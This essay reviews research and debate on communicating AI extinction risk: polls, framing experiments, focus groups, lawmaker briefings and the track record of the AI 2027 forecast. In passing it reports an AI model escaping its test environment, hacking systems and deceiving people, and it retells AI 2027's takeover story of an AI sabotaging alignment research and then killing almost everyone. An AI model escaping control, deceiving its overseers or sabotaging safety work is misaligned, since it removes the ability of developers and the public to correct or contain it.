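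Some of their own evidence counts against the idea that reminders of death put people off. Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed low even after the Center for AI Safety's statement in 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when newspapers covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose at the same time. Few news stories remind people of death more strongly than a teenager's suicide. The lack of a personal connection to extinction explains the difference better, since any parent can imagine losing a child.

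Nuclear war is a difficult case for all three explanations, because the 1983 film *The Day After* showed its effects and moved public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that the film's audience had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many viewers remembered the Second World War. If they are right, people can take the end of the world seriously when they have already seen something like its early stages.

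### After Hugging Face

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened to a script. In the July 2026 round, participants heard the argument that people should fear a catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of one. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

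For the August round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the attack on Hugging Face, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked other systems and deceived people. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded speculative in July now seemed plausible, and people began comparing the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

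Engagious recommends starting with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then telling the Hugging Face story, and only then describing future catastrophes. It suggests ending with specific laws, because conservatives accepted particular measures more readily than "more regulation".

The groups were small, and Engagious reports its impressions without figures. It also made other changes to the script between rounds, such as dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants didn't believe about themselves, and admitting that the danger sounded like science fiction. The story may therefore explain only part of the result. Still, the result fits what the sceptics told the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023, that events outside the laboratory would move them more than arguments or published tests.

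Participants in the July round supported all six policies Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about a catastrophe. A campaigner for those policies may not need to persuade people that AI could cause extinction.

### The case for saying it plainly

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares rejects any plan to start with a topic other than extinction. He argues that people notice when campaigners focus on a problem they privately consider secondary, and stop trusting them. In his experience, frank conversations about superintelligence go better than ones about deepfakes. He also argues that laws against deepfakes, or even against terrorists using AI, would not stop a company from building a superintelligence, and that there may not be time to lead people slowly from familiar problems to unfamiliar ones.

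The point about time depends on timelines, since a campaigner who expects superintelligence in 2060 can proceed gradually. The point about honesty applies only to people who hide what they think. Someone who believes that job losses are serious is not deceiving anyone by mentioning them first. But Trippenbach and colleagues have published their hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to protection against catastrophe, so an opponent could easily accuse such a campaign of having a hidden purpose.

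The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, in which its leader, Soares, describes a dinner with an elected official. He urged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied with a much bigger worry, that superintelligence might start wiping everyone out in as little as three years.

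Soares also points to the reception of his book. He and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals for an endorsement. Five praised the book strongly, one had no time, and one, the retired general Jack Shanahan, gave qualified support. Shanahan doubted that AI was on course to cause extinction but still wanted precautions. Soares acknowledges that this evidence is selective. Most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment, and the members of Congress who praised the book in private would not do so in public.

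A dispute between Soares and a friend shows how hard it is to learn from a single campaign. The friend helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. After the governor vetoed it, the friend concluded that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have passed in a weaker form. Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because people who really expected everyone to die would ask for more than paperwork, and the mismatch between the fear and the request looked "fishy". He concedes that the veto fits both explanations and doesn't show which is right.

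### What lawmakers signed

The campaign group ControlAI has tried the direct approach on a larger scale. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes meetings with members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures between late 2024 and May 2025. More than four-fifths of the lawmakers knew little about AI beyond occasional use of a chatbot. One in three agreed to support the campaign publicly, although the group had heard at the start that lawmakers would never endorse such strong wording.

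García Martínez starts by showing the lawmaker the 2023 statement and the list of people who signed it. A stranger from a campaign group who opened with only the claim that AI could cause extinction would have to prove it. If the lawmaker suspects the company bosses on the list of advertising, García Martínez points to Hinton and Bengio, and to employees who were willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

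This appeal to experts did worst in AI Impacts' polls, and it resembles the one that failed with conservatives in July. The setting may explain the difference, since a lawmaker had up to 45 minutes to ask what the experts were afraid of and a poll respondent only had a few lines of text to read.

Most of the objections were that AI wasn't powerful or that somebody else would deal with it. One staff member said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop it from building anything too dangerous. Others doubted that governments could manage AI when they had failed to remove videos of suicides from the internet. García Martínez answers that this is a reason to act before the technology is released.

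*How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza, reports that 125 lawmakers had signed by 5 May 2026. Among those who came to a meeting not already supporting the campaign, about 48.5% signed. The assessment comes from members of a community that ControlAI staff founded, a connection they disclose. The rate also covers only people willing to attend, and the 125 are about 9% of all British parliamentarians.

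The statement the lawmakers signed is milder than the briefings. It mentions extinction only once, to report that Nobel laureates, scientists and company bosses have called preventing it a priority. It directly claims that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and it asks the government to keep an existing promise to regulate the most powerful AI. Someone who thinks extinction very unlikely could honestly sign it. The campaign is good evidence that talk of extinction doesn't drive lawmakers away, but much weaker evidence that it leads them to expect extinction.

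In March 2026, eleven of them, MPs from three parties, went further and backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The House of Commons had not yet considered the amendment when lgonza wrote.

In the United States, such conversations still often happen in private. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (The Next Web) reports that Sanders invited senators of both parties to hear from Hinton, Tegmark and Cotra in September 2026.

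### Whether extinction stories crowd out other harms

Critics often say that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi tested this claim in three experiments between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 of them British and the rest American.

Each experiment had four groups. Three of them read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group's headlines presented AI as an existential threat, another's described its immediate harms, and the third's praised its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would not differ between groups. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely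 these were within ten years and how much they would matter.

The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's ability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both the first experiment and the third, which repeated it. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms.

Only the second experiment showed any sign that warnings of extinction distract from immediate harms. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance after correcting for the number of hypotheses. In the third and largest experiment, the rating was 0.11 points higher, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Participants in that experiment thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

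Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that much of the population may be "constitutionally incapable" of engaging with extinction. That is hard to believe given these experiments, in which a few headlines moved people slightly in the expected direction.

These findings don't answer the critics' whole case, though. A person can rate two dangers ten out of ten, but a parliament that spends a month on one has a month less for the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that the result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention, which are closer to what the critics have in mind. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument, executives dominate the debate and politicians write laws for future systems instead of present ones. Both could happen even if newspaper readers stayed just as worried about deepfakes.

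### Why worried people rank AI low

Campaigners need to do little more to make people worry about extinction from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters that included two harder questions, whether extinction was likely and whether AI was among the most important issues. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* gives a figure for concern about technology in general.

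| What people said | Share | Poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 41% | YouGov, March 2026 |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | Jain, May–June 2026 |
| AI is one of their two top issues | 6% | Jain, May–June 2026 |

Much of the drop from 73% to 6% comes from the difference between the questions. People give nothing up by saying they are concerned, and they can be concerned about a risk that has only a 5% chance of happening. They can also be concerned about many things at once. In YouGov's survey, 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation and 79% about its effect on children's development. When asked for their top two issues, voters have to weigh AI against everything else in their lives.

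In Jain's figures, a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI in their top two, which leaves about 2% who did both. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these numbers approximate, but expecting AI to end humanity seems to have had almost no effect on how voters ranked it.

Jain thinks the danger stays theoretical until people see AI affecting their own lives. In the same poll, voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, the two where AI has already advanced furthest. Once people see such effects, opinion could change quickly, as it did on abortion after the US Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Jain's colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that only a crisis will change opinion. The reaction to Hugging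 Face suggests that a fairly small crisis might be enough if people hear about it.

The expected date of extinction may matter too, because a voter can think extinction likely but expect it long after their own death. But in Menon and Zhang's experiment, just telling people a nearer date hardly changed their worries about work. Voters may also think there is nothing they can do. If they think no candidate has a remedy, they have little reason to choose between candidates on this issue, however frightened they are.

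"Concern about human survival" may also reflect fear of people misusing AI rather than fear of a machine with its own goals. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

Worry about extinction now differs by political ideology as well. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figure had risen to 61% among liberals and was 44% among conservatives. A warning of extinction may therefore increasingly sound like a liberal opinion.

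### Whether the support carries over

Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about everyday harms will produce laws that also protect against catastrophe. A scandal over a suicide linked to a chatbot could lead to compulsory testing, independent audits, liability for damage and protection for whistleblowers. Separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy eventually merged into environmental policy in a similar way. They admit that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots.

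Some of these measures would apply to extinction risk better than others. An employee who reports a dangerous experiment needs the same protection as one who reports a danger to children. But testing before release would not catch the unreleased systems that worry Cotra, and liability would not work if no one survived to sue.

Voters seem willing to support stronger measures if campaigners ask for them. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters in which 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% thought companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points on the first question and one on the second. Both questions lacked a counterargument, which tends to produce agreement.

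When the institute made people choose, 66% preferred mandatory safety standards and 21% a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's. The same ban won by 63% to 17% when the alternative was no regulation. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

The survey result may be less bad than it looks for Soares, who wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The standards in the survey included preventing AI from evading human control, and Soares thinks nobody knows how to do that with a superintelligence. If he is right, a law requiring companies to prove they could control such a system before building it would work as a ban until somebody found the proof, though a law requiring only an annual report would not.

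## The case for and against putting a date on the danger

Campaigners who warn that AI could kill everyone have to decide whether to say when. A date makes the warning urgent and lets people check it. But if the date passes without a catastrophe, listeners may dismiss the whole warning, including the parts that never depended on the date.

The most prominent dated warning is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which describes in stages, and later month by month, how people might lose control of AI. Eli Lifland, one of its five authors, retells the plot in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast about AI safety research.

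### What AI 2027 forecast

By early 2026, AI is helping a fictional American company, OpenBrain, to improve its software 1.5 times as fast as people could alone. In early 2027 the AI is doing close to all of the company's programming, and China steals the model. Each generation of AI then speeds up work on the next, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence. Meanwhile there are signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to align it. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

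The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company races on, AI systems end up running the economy and the government, and in 2030 they kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and narrowly keeps control. Lifland says the team also tried to write a happy ending that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't make the international politics believable.

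AI 2027 is written as a story because its authors thought nobody had worked out in detail what an AI takeover would look like, which makes it a reply of sorts to sceptics who ask "But how?" Lifland also thinks a scenario feels more real than an abstract argument and that more people will read it to the end. He and his co-authors wanted claims precise enough for others to check later, and they offered prizes for the best rival scenarios.

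The date was less firm than the title suggested. By the time of publication, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028, and some colleagues expected it later still. The team kept 2027 because they thought it was one of the most likely years and because rewriting the story around another date would have taken a lot of work. At launch, *Introducing AI 2027*, on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, described the scenario as 80th-percentile fast, meaning that about four in five of the futures the team imagined would be slower.

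A story like this tends to run too fast even if every step is plausible. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. Leaving it out is the best guess for any single month, but over three years there is a two-in-three chance that it happens at least once. Soon after publication, a researcher at MIRI made the related point that wars, tariffs and new laws can delay AI by more than any lucky breakthrough can speed it up. The researcher predicted that people would look back and find the scenario too fast, and wished for a more prominent warning about this.

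"AI 2027" reached far more people than the team had expected. Bengio recommended it, while noting that nobody has a crystal ball. JD Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to refer to it in an interview the month after its release. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a well-known critic of AI hype, called it a "work of fiction". Lifland was pleased with most of the attention but says the title made people focus on the date more than he had expected. Some readers fixed on 2027 exactly, and others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median forecast.

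### How the forecast has held up

The team moved its dates later over the rest of 2025, and newspapers reported this as a retreat. The Independent did quote the explanation that the team's forecasts had been later than 2027 from the start. The team had added a note saying so to the top of the scenario in November 2025, seven months after publication. It also wrote to the publications it thought had got the story wrong. According to the AI Futures Project, only one replied, and it denied making any mistake.

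The authors have also compared events with the scenario several times.

| When | Result | What it implied |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Measurable progress about 65% as fast as in the scenario | The rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 |
| August 2026 | About 70–90% as fast | At 75%, AI could replace a company's programmers in mid-2027 |
| November 2026 | AI's contribution to the speed of research at Anthropic five months ahead of the scenario | AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027 |

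*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives the details behind the first row. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The best score on a well-known coding test rose much more slowly than predicted, from 72% at the time of the forecast to 74.5% in mid-2025, when it was expected to reach 85%. By August, Lifland and colleagues had found two larger misses. In the scenario, China merges its AI companies' work into one national effort in mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The public also pays much more attention to AI in the scenario, but the survey Lifland and colleagues had chosen to measure this showed no change.

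A critic objected that the 65% figure made the scenario look too accurate, because it included measures such as test scores and data centre construction. On the measure most important to the plot, how much AI speeds up AI research, the authors' own estimate was only 17% of what they had predicted. The objection was a good one at the time, but following METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues now find the real world ahead of the scenario on this same measure. METR's estimate is uncertain (Anthropic could be progressing anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast as it used to), so the new finding may not last either.

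As of December 2026, it is too early to say whether the scenario was right, because the theft, the intelligence explosion and the committee's vote are all set in 2027. Its authors give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. So far they have expected progress to be faster than it was, but their error has been smaller than that of most people, who expected it to be slower. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against the previous 18 months and found that superforecasters, the public and AI experts had all underestimated the pace. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the advances they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

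### What a date is good for

A forecast that comes true can lead people to take its author seriously. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, which predicted several developments, including AI models that reason step by step and American controls on chip exports. Astral Codex Ten notes that a reader who missed the publication date could mistake it for a slightly garbled history of the years that followed. OpenAI hired him a year after he published it. He would not have drawn this attention if he had written only that AI would become very important.

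Precise forecasts also let critics find mistakes. Two critics found problems in the model behind AI 2027's dates, and the authors corrected it, though Lifland still thinks such modelling has some value. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for committing to a date, despite putting the chance that the company is right at about 6%. It says it would have been better if Anthropic had also predicted some intermediate steps, so that people could check its progress before the deadline.

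Honesty can also be a reason to give a date. In 2025 someone asked on the forum LessWrong whether AI 2027 reflected a sincere belief that AGI was so close, or used a date near enough to frighten people. Kokotajlo replied that he had believed it. If he had kept quiet to protect his reputation, he would have been doing what Soares criticises in campaigners who talk about deepfakes while privately fearing extinction. But honesty also requires giving the whole forecast, and the title gives only one year.

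The argument that dates create urgency has the weakest evidence. Lifland believes many readers came to take fast progress more seriously, but nobody seems to have measured this. In Menon and Zhang's experiment on fears of unemployment, a forecast for 2060 had a clearer effect on people's worry than one for 2026.

### The fear of a backlash

In 2023, as scientists and politicians began to talk openly about extinction from AI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, worried that the campaign might be succeeding too soon. He thought AI able to cause extinction was probably more than ten years away, and perhaps more than 20 or 30. If so, by 2028 people would have seen AI's benefits and some of its everyday harms but nothing close to a catastrophe, and the alarm of 2023 would look silly. Leaders who had already risked their reputations once would then be harder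 to persuade, just as the real danger was starting.

He recommended saying that such AI could well be more than a decade away, that nobody could rule out it coming sooner, and that some choices could not wait either way. He also advised campaigners not to antagonise people who work on present harms, since those people might end up looking right.

One reader replied that even if transformative AI was 20 or 30 years off, AI would be doing such impressive things by 2033 that few people would accuse the campaigners of 2023 of crying wolf. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this quite likely. Another reader disagreed, saying that impressive and apparently harmless AI might convince people that "doomers" had delayed something wonderful.

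There has been no general backlash yet, and most Americans still say they are concerned about AI threatening human survival. This doesn't show that Ó hÉigeartaigh was wrong, because he was worried about what would happen if progress was slow, and it has been fast. Some sceptics, such as Nathan Lambert, hold earlier missed predictions against people warning now, though.

The LessWrong post that questioned the authors' motives also proposed a test. It argued that predictions of doom can spread because they are frightening, whether or not they are accurate, and that people who had absorbed them should calm down and think again if life still felt much the same in 2028. Several readers thought 2028 was too early. One said that most people with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so a quiet 2028 would barely test roughly 80% of the forecasts on record. Another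 preferred 2032 or 2034, because companies can't keep multiplying their spending on computing power much beyond 2030, and progress should slow after that if AGI hasn't arrived. The post's author accepted that forecasts differed more than outsiders realised, but replied that ten years is a long time to stay frightened while waiting for a test.

According to the same discussion, outsiders had that impression because AI 2027 had its own website, a well-known blogger to polish the prose and a popular video, while people who expected AGI in 2034 had nothing comparable. If 2027 is uneventful, the people with later timelines may lose credibility over a forecast they didn't make.

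In the discussion of his *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky objected to the title *AI 2027*. He accused Kokotajlo and his colleagues of "sacrificing credibility come 2027" for a short-term gain, at the expense of people who had been more careful. Kokotajlo replied that they would probably have changed the title if Yudkowsky had complained before publication. With hindsight, he thought *What Superintelligence Looks Like* would have been better, though a colleague pointed out that the web address they had planned for that version also contained "2027". Another reader thought the title hardly mattered. If AI is obviously transforming the world by the end of 2027, the reader argued, nobody will hold the year against them, and if it isn't, calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have protected their credibility.

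### Who has cried wolf

Some people think safety advocates' predictions have already hurt their credibility. At a *New York Times* conference, the journalist Kevin Roose said people were starting to discount these predictions because AI companies release new systems that "keep not ending the world". In early 2025, a writer who shares the advocates' concerns checked the accusations of failed predictions he or she had collected and found that none included an example. The writer also asked publicly for examples, but received none that was both specific and already wrong.

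The closest example to a dated prediction of disaster was a claim that the protest group StopAI had once said any model above a fairly low threshold of computing power risked sudden extinction, and had later deleted the statement. The writer couldn't confirm this. Other supposed examples, such as the 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, were calls for regulation that gave no date for a disaster, and people can want precautions without predicting that a disaster will happen soon.

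A sympathiser asking mostly sympathetic followers could easily miss something, and Yudkowsky's record is a better target for critics. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* argues that at each stage of his career he has made a dramatic and seemingly overconfident prediction about technology and its risks, without obviously learning from the earlier ones. As a young man, for example, he expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. This was a failed prediction by a prominent person, though not about AI.

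The best-known dated forecasts about AI have yet to be proved right or wrong, and most concern what AI will be able to do rather than when it will kill people.

| Forecast | When it could fail |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" by early 2027 | Within months |
| Christiano, November 2026: "maybe" a 20% chance of disaster from misaligned AI within a year | Never on its own, since he gives an 80% chance that it won't happen |
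| Yudkowsky's bet with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI will end the world before 2030 | January 2030 |
| Hinton, 2023: AI smarter than people in 5 to 20 years | 2043 |

Sceptics also compare AI with technologies that frightened earlier generations. Sarah Guo, an investor who spoke at the same conference as Roose, said that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. The writer who searched for failed predictions also checked this, and found no serious claim that either technology would end the world. Victorian doctors did warn that the motion of trains could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers were horrified when overhead wires electrocuted a telegraph worker in public. In 2008 a man in Hawaii went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, because he thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth.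 Physicists agreed that the collider posed no danger, whereas AI researchers disagree about whether AI does.

The Y2K bug is a closer comparison. Experts warned that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Very little happened, partly because programmers had spent more than a decade fixing the problem, so the warning wasn't necessarily false. But the episode shows that people who prevent a disaster predicted for a known date may be mocked instead of thanked.

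None of this answers the best historical comparison, which is overpopulation. Blake, one of the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project, mentioned it, and Ó hÉigeartaigh raised a similar case, the 1972 report *The Limits to Growth*. Qualified people made those warnings, using models and graphs, and many people now remember them as false alarms. A campaigner who says experts have never been wrong about this sort of thing will lose the argument.

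### Whether plans need a date

Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, thinks campaigners should mostly stop talking about timelines. In her view, people have known for years that the danger is too great and too close, and a good policy doesn't depend on the exact year. She says a plan that changes with every new forecast is too fragile. She thinks an indefinite pause on building more powerful models, until it is safe to continue, makes sense whether AGI is three years away or 15.

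She has also seen forecasts lead to bad decisions. Many people act as though anything after their median date for AGI were worth nothing. They abandon projects that would do the most good in 2029 because their median date is earlier, and replace them with something quicker and worse. Suppose a campaign for a new law would succeed at the end of 2028, and there is a 50% chance of AGI before then. If the law would be useless after AGI arrives, the campaign keeps half its value, so switching makes sense only if the quicker project is worth more than half as much.

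One reader agreed that people should plan for a range of dates but thought better forecasts were still very useful. Most people, including many who will make the important decisions, don't yet believe that AI could change the world within a decade, and careful forecasting has helped get governments' attention. Elmore answered that forecasts cause panic and lead people to quibble over details instead of facing the evidence. The reader replied that a specific forecast can also pull people out of a vague fatalism, and that the published models sometimes give later dates than the gossip in San Francisco.

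Elmore is right about her own policy, but hers is unusually simple. A foundation choosing between a two-year project and a 20-year training programme has to assume something about dates. Yudkowsky complains in his post that mistaken timelines controlled how Open Philanthropy and other effective altruists spent their money. Funders could also make the opposite mistake. If they all accept that AGI will probably come within ten years and pay only for what looks most urgent, projects that need 30 years will get nothing, although everyone agrees that AGI might take that long.

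### Predicting the outcome but not the date

MIRI's researchers argue that it is easier to predict what superintelligence would do than when somebody will build it. Similarly, anyone can predict that the best chess program will beat an amateur, without knowing its moves or how long the game will last.

Bensinger and colleagues make the case without giving a date. They argue that AI will not stop at human level, because it took only a year to go from never beating a professional at Go to never losing to one. They also think that any AI able to finish long and difficult projects will pursue its goals persistently, so instrumental convergence applies to it. They add that developers can't choose the goals that today's systems acquire in training. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction at 90% or more if governments don't intervene.

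If 2027 passed without incident, that would not count against an argument that sets no date. This is an advantage in a campaign, but people are entitled to distrust a prediction of disaster that can be postponed forever. The argument also gives no reason to act this year. Bensinger and colleagues therefore add a rough timeline. Writing in 2025, they said they would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if it were still two decades away.

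Avoiding dates is also hard in practice. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, a critic pointed out that Yudkowsky had attacked forecasts centred on 2050 but had hardly ever objected to much earlier ones, and had once tweeted about children not living to see kindergarten. The critic thought this amounted to an unstated forecast of about 2028 to 2030, which nobody could hold him to.

The larger problem is that the outcome may be no easier to predict than the date. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts and superforecasters now nearly agree about when AGI will arrive, but similar groups in its 2022 tournament were far apart on the chance of extinction. A sceptic who thinks AI will remain a tool disagrees with MIRI about the outcome, which MIRI considers easy to predict. Leaving out the date removes a distraction but doesn't settle that disagreement.

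### How to be wrong about 2028

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. Even if the forecast is good, there is a 50% chance that AGI won't arrive by then and newspapers will report that the forecaster was wrong. How much trust should the forecaster lose if that happens?

That depends on what others predicted. Suppose a sceptic gave AGI only a 5% chance of arriving by 2028. If it doesn't arrive, the evidence favours the sceptic over the forecaster by a ratio of 1.9, because the sceptic gave that outcome a 95% chance and the forecaster gave it 50%. The table compares this with the case of a forecaster who was almost certain.

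| Chance given to AGI by the end of 2028 | If it doesn't arrive | If it does |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 to 1 for the sceptic | 10 to 1 for the forecaster |
| 95% | 19 to 1 for the sceptic | 19 to 1 for the forecaster |

Suppose a forecaster gave a 50% chance of some AI development by a certain date, a sceptic ruled it out, and the date has passed without it. Someone who had trusted both equally should still give the forecaster about a one-in-three chance of having understood AI better. If the forecaster had said 95%, that chance would fall to about one in 20. An even-odds forecast therefore risks little and could gain a lot, provided people remember it was even odds.

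Stating a forecast as a probability doesn't excuse endless postponement. If a forecaster says "an even chance in the next two years" five times in a row, and each time the two years pass without the event, the odds were probably too high. Had they been right, a run of five misses would happen only about 3% of the time.

The forecaster should also work out in advance how a missed date would change the estimated risk. Suppose the forecast for AGI is 50% by the end of 2028, 30% between 2029 and 2035, 15% later and 5% never, and that AGI would have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe whenever it came. The total risk is 95% of 20%, or 19%. If 2028 passes without AGI, the probabilities of the other outcomes double to 60%, 30% and 10%, and the total risk becomes 90% of 20%, or 18%. The forecaster's expected date has moved considerably, but the risk has fallen by only one percentage point, and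 the forecaster should still expect AGI by 2035. If extra time for research makes AI safer, the risk estimate should fall further, and the forecaster should say so.

Forecasters should also state whether their dates assume that nobody slows AI down. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have given dates for AI developed as fast as is technically possible, so a successful pause would not make their forecast wrong. This protects them from what happened to the Y2K programmers, whose repairs prevented so many failures that many people thought the danger had been exaggerated. But forecasters could excuse a missed date by counting any new regulation as a slowdown, so they should specify beforehand what counts as one.

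A campaigner could say all this in three sentences: "There is about an even chance that AI will be able to do all AI research by the end of 2028, unless governments limit the computing power that companies can use. If AI still isn't speeding up research much by the end of 2027, I will move my date several years later. Nobody yet knows how to control such an AI, whenever it comes, and I want that problem solved first." A sceptic can check the first two sentences against events, but needs an argument about control to answer the third.

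The qualifications also have to reach readers along with the headline date, and most of those in *AI 2027* did not. The AI Futures Project published its next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The title again includes a year, but the scenario sets out what the group thinks governments should do, so events in 2040 can't prove it wrong in the same way.
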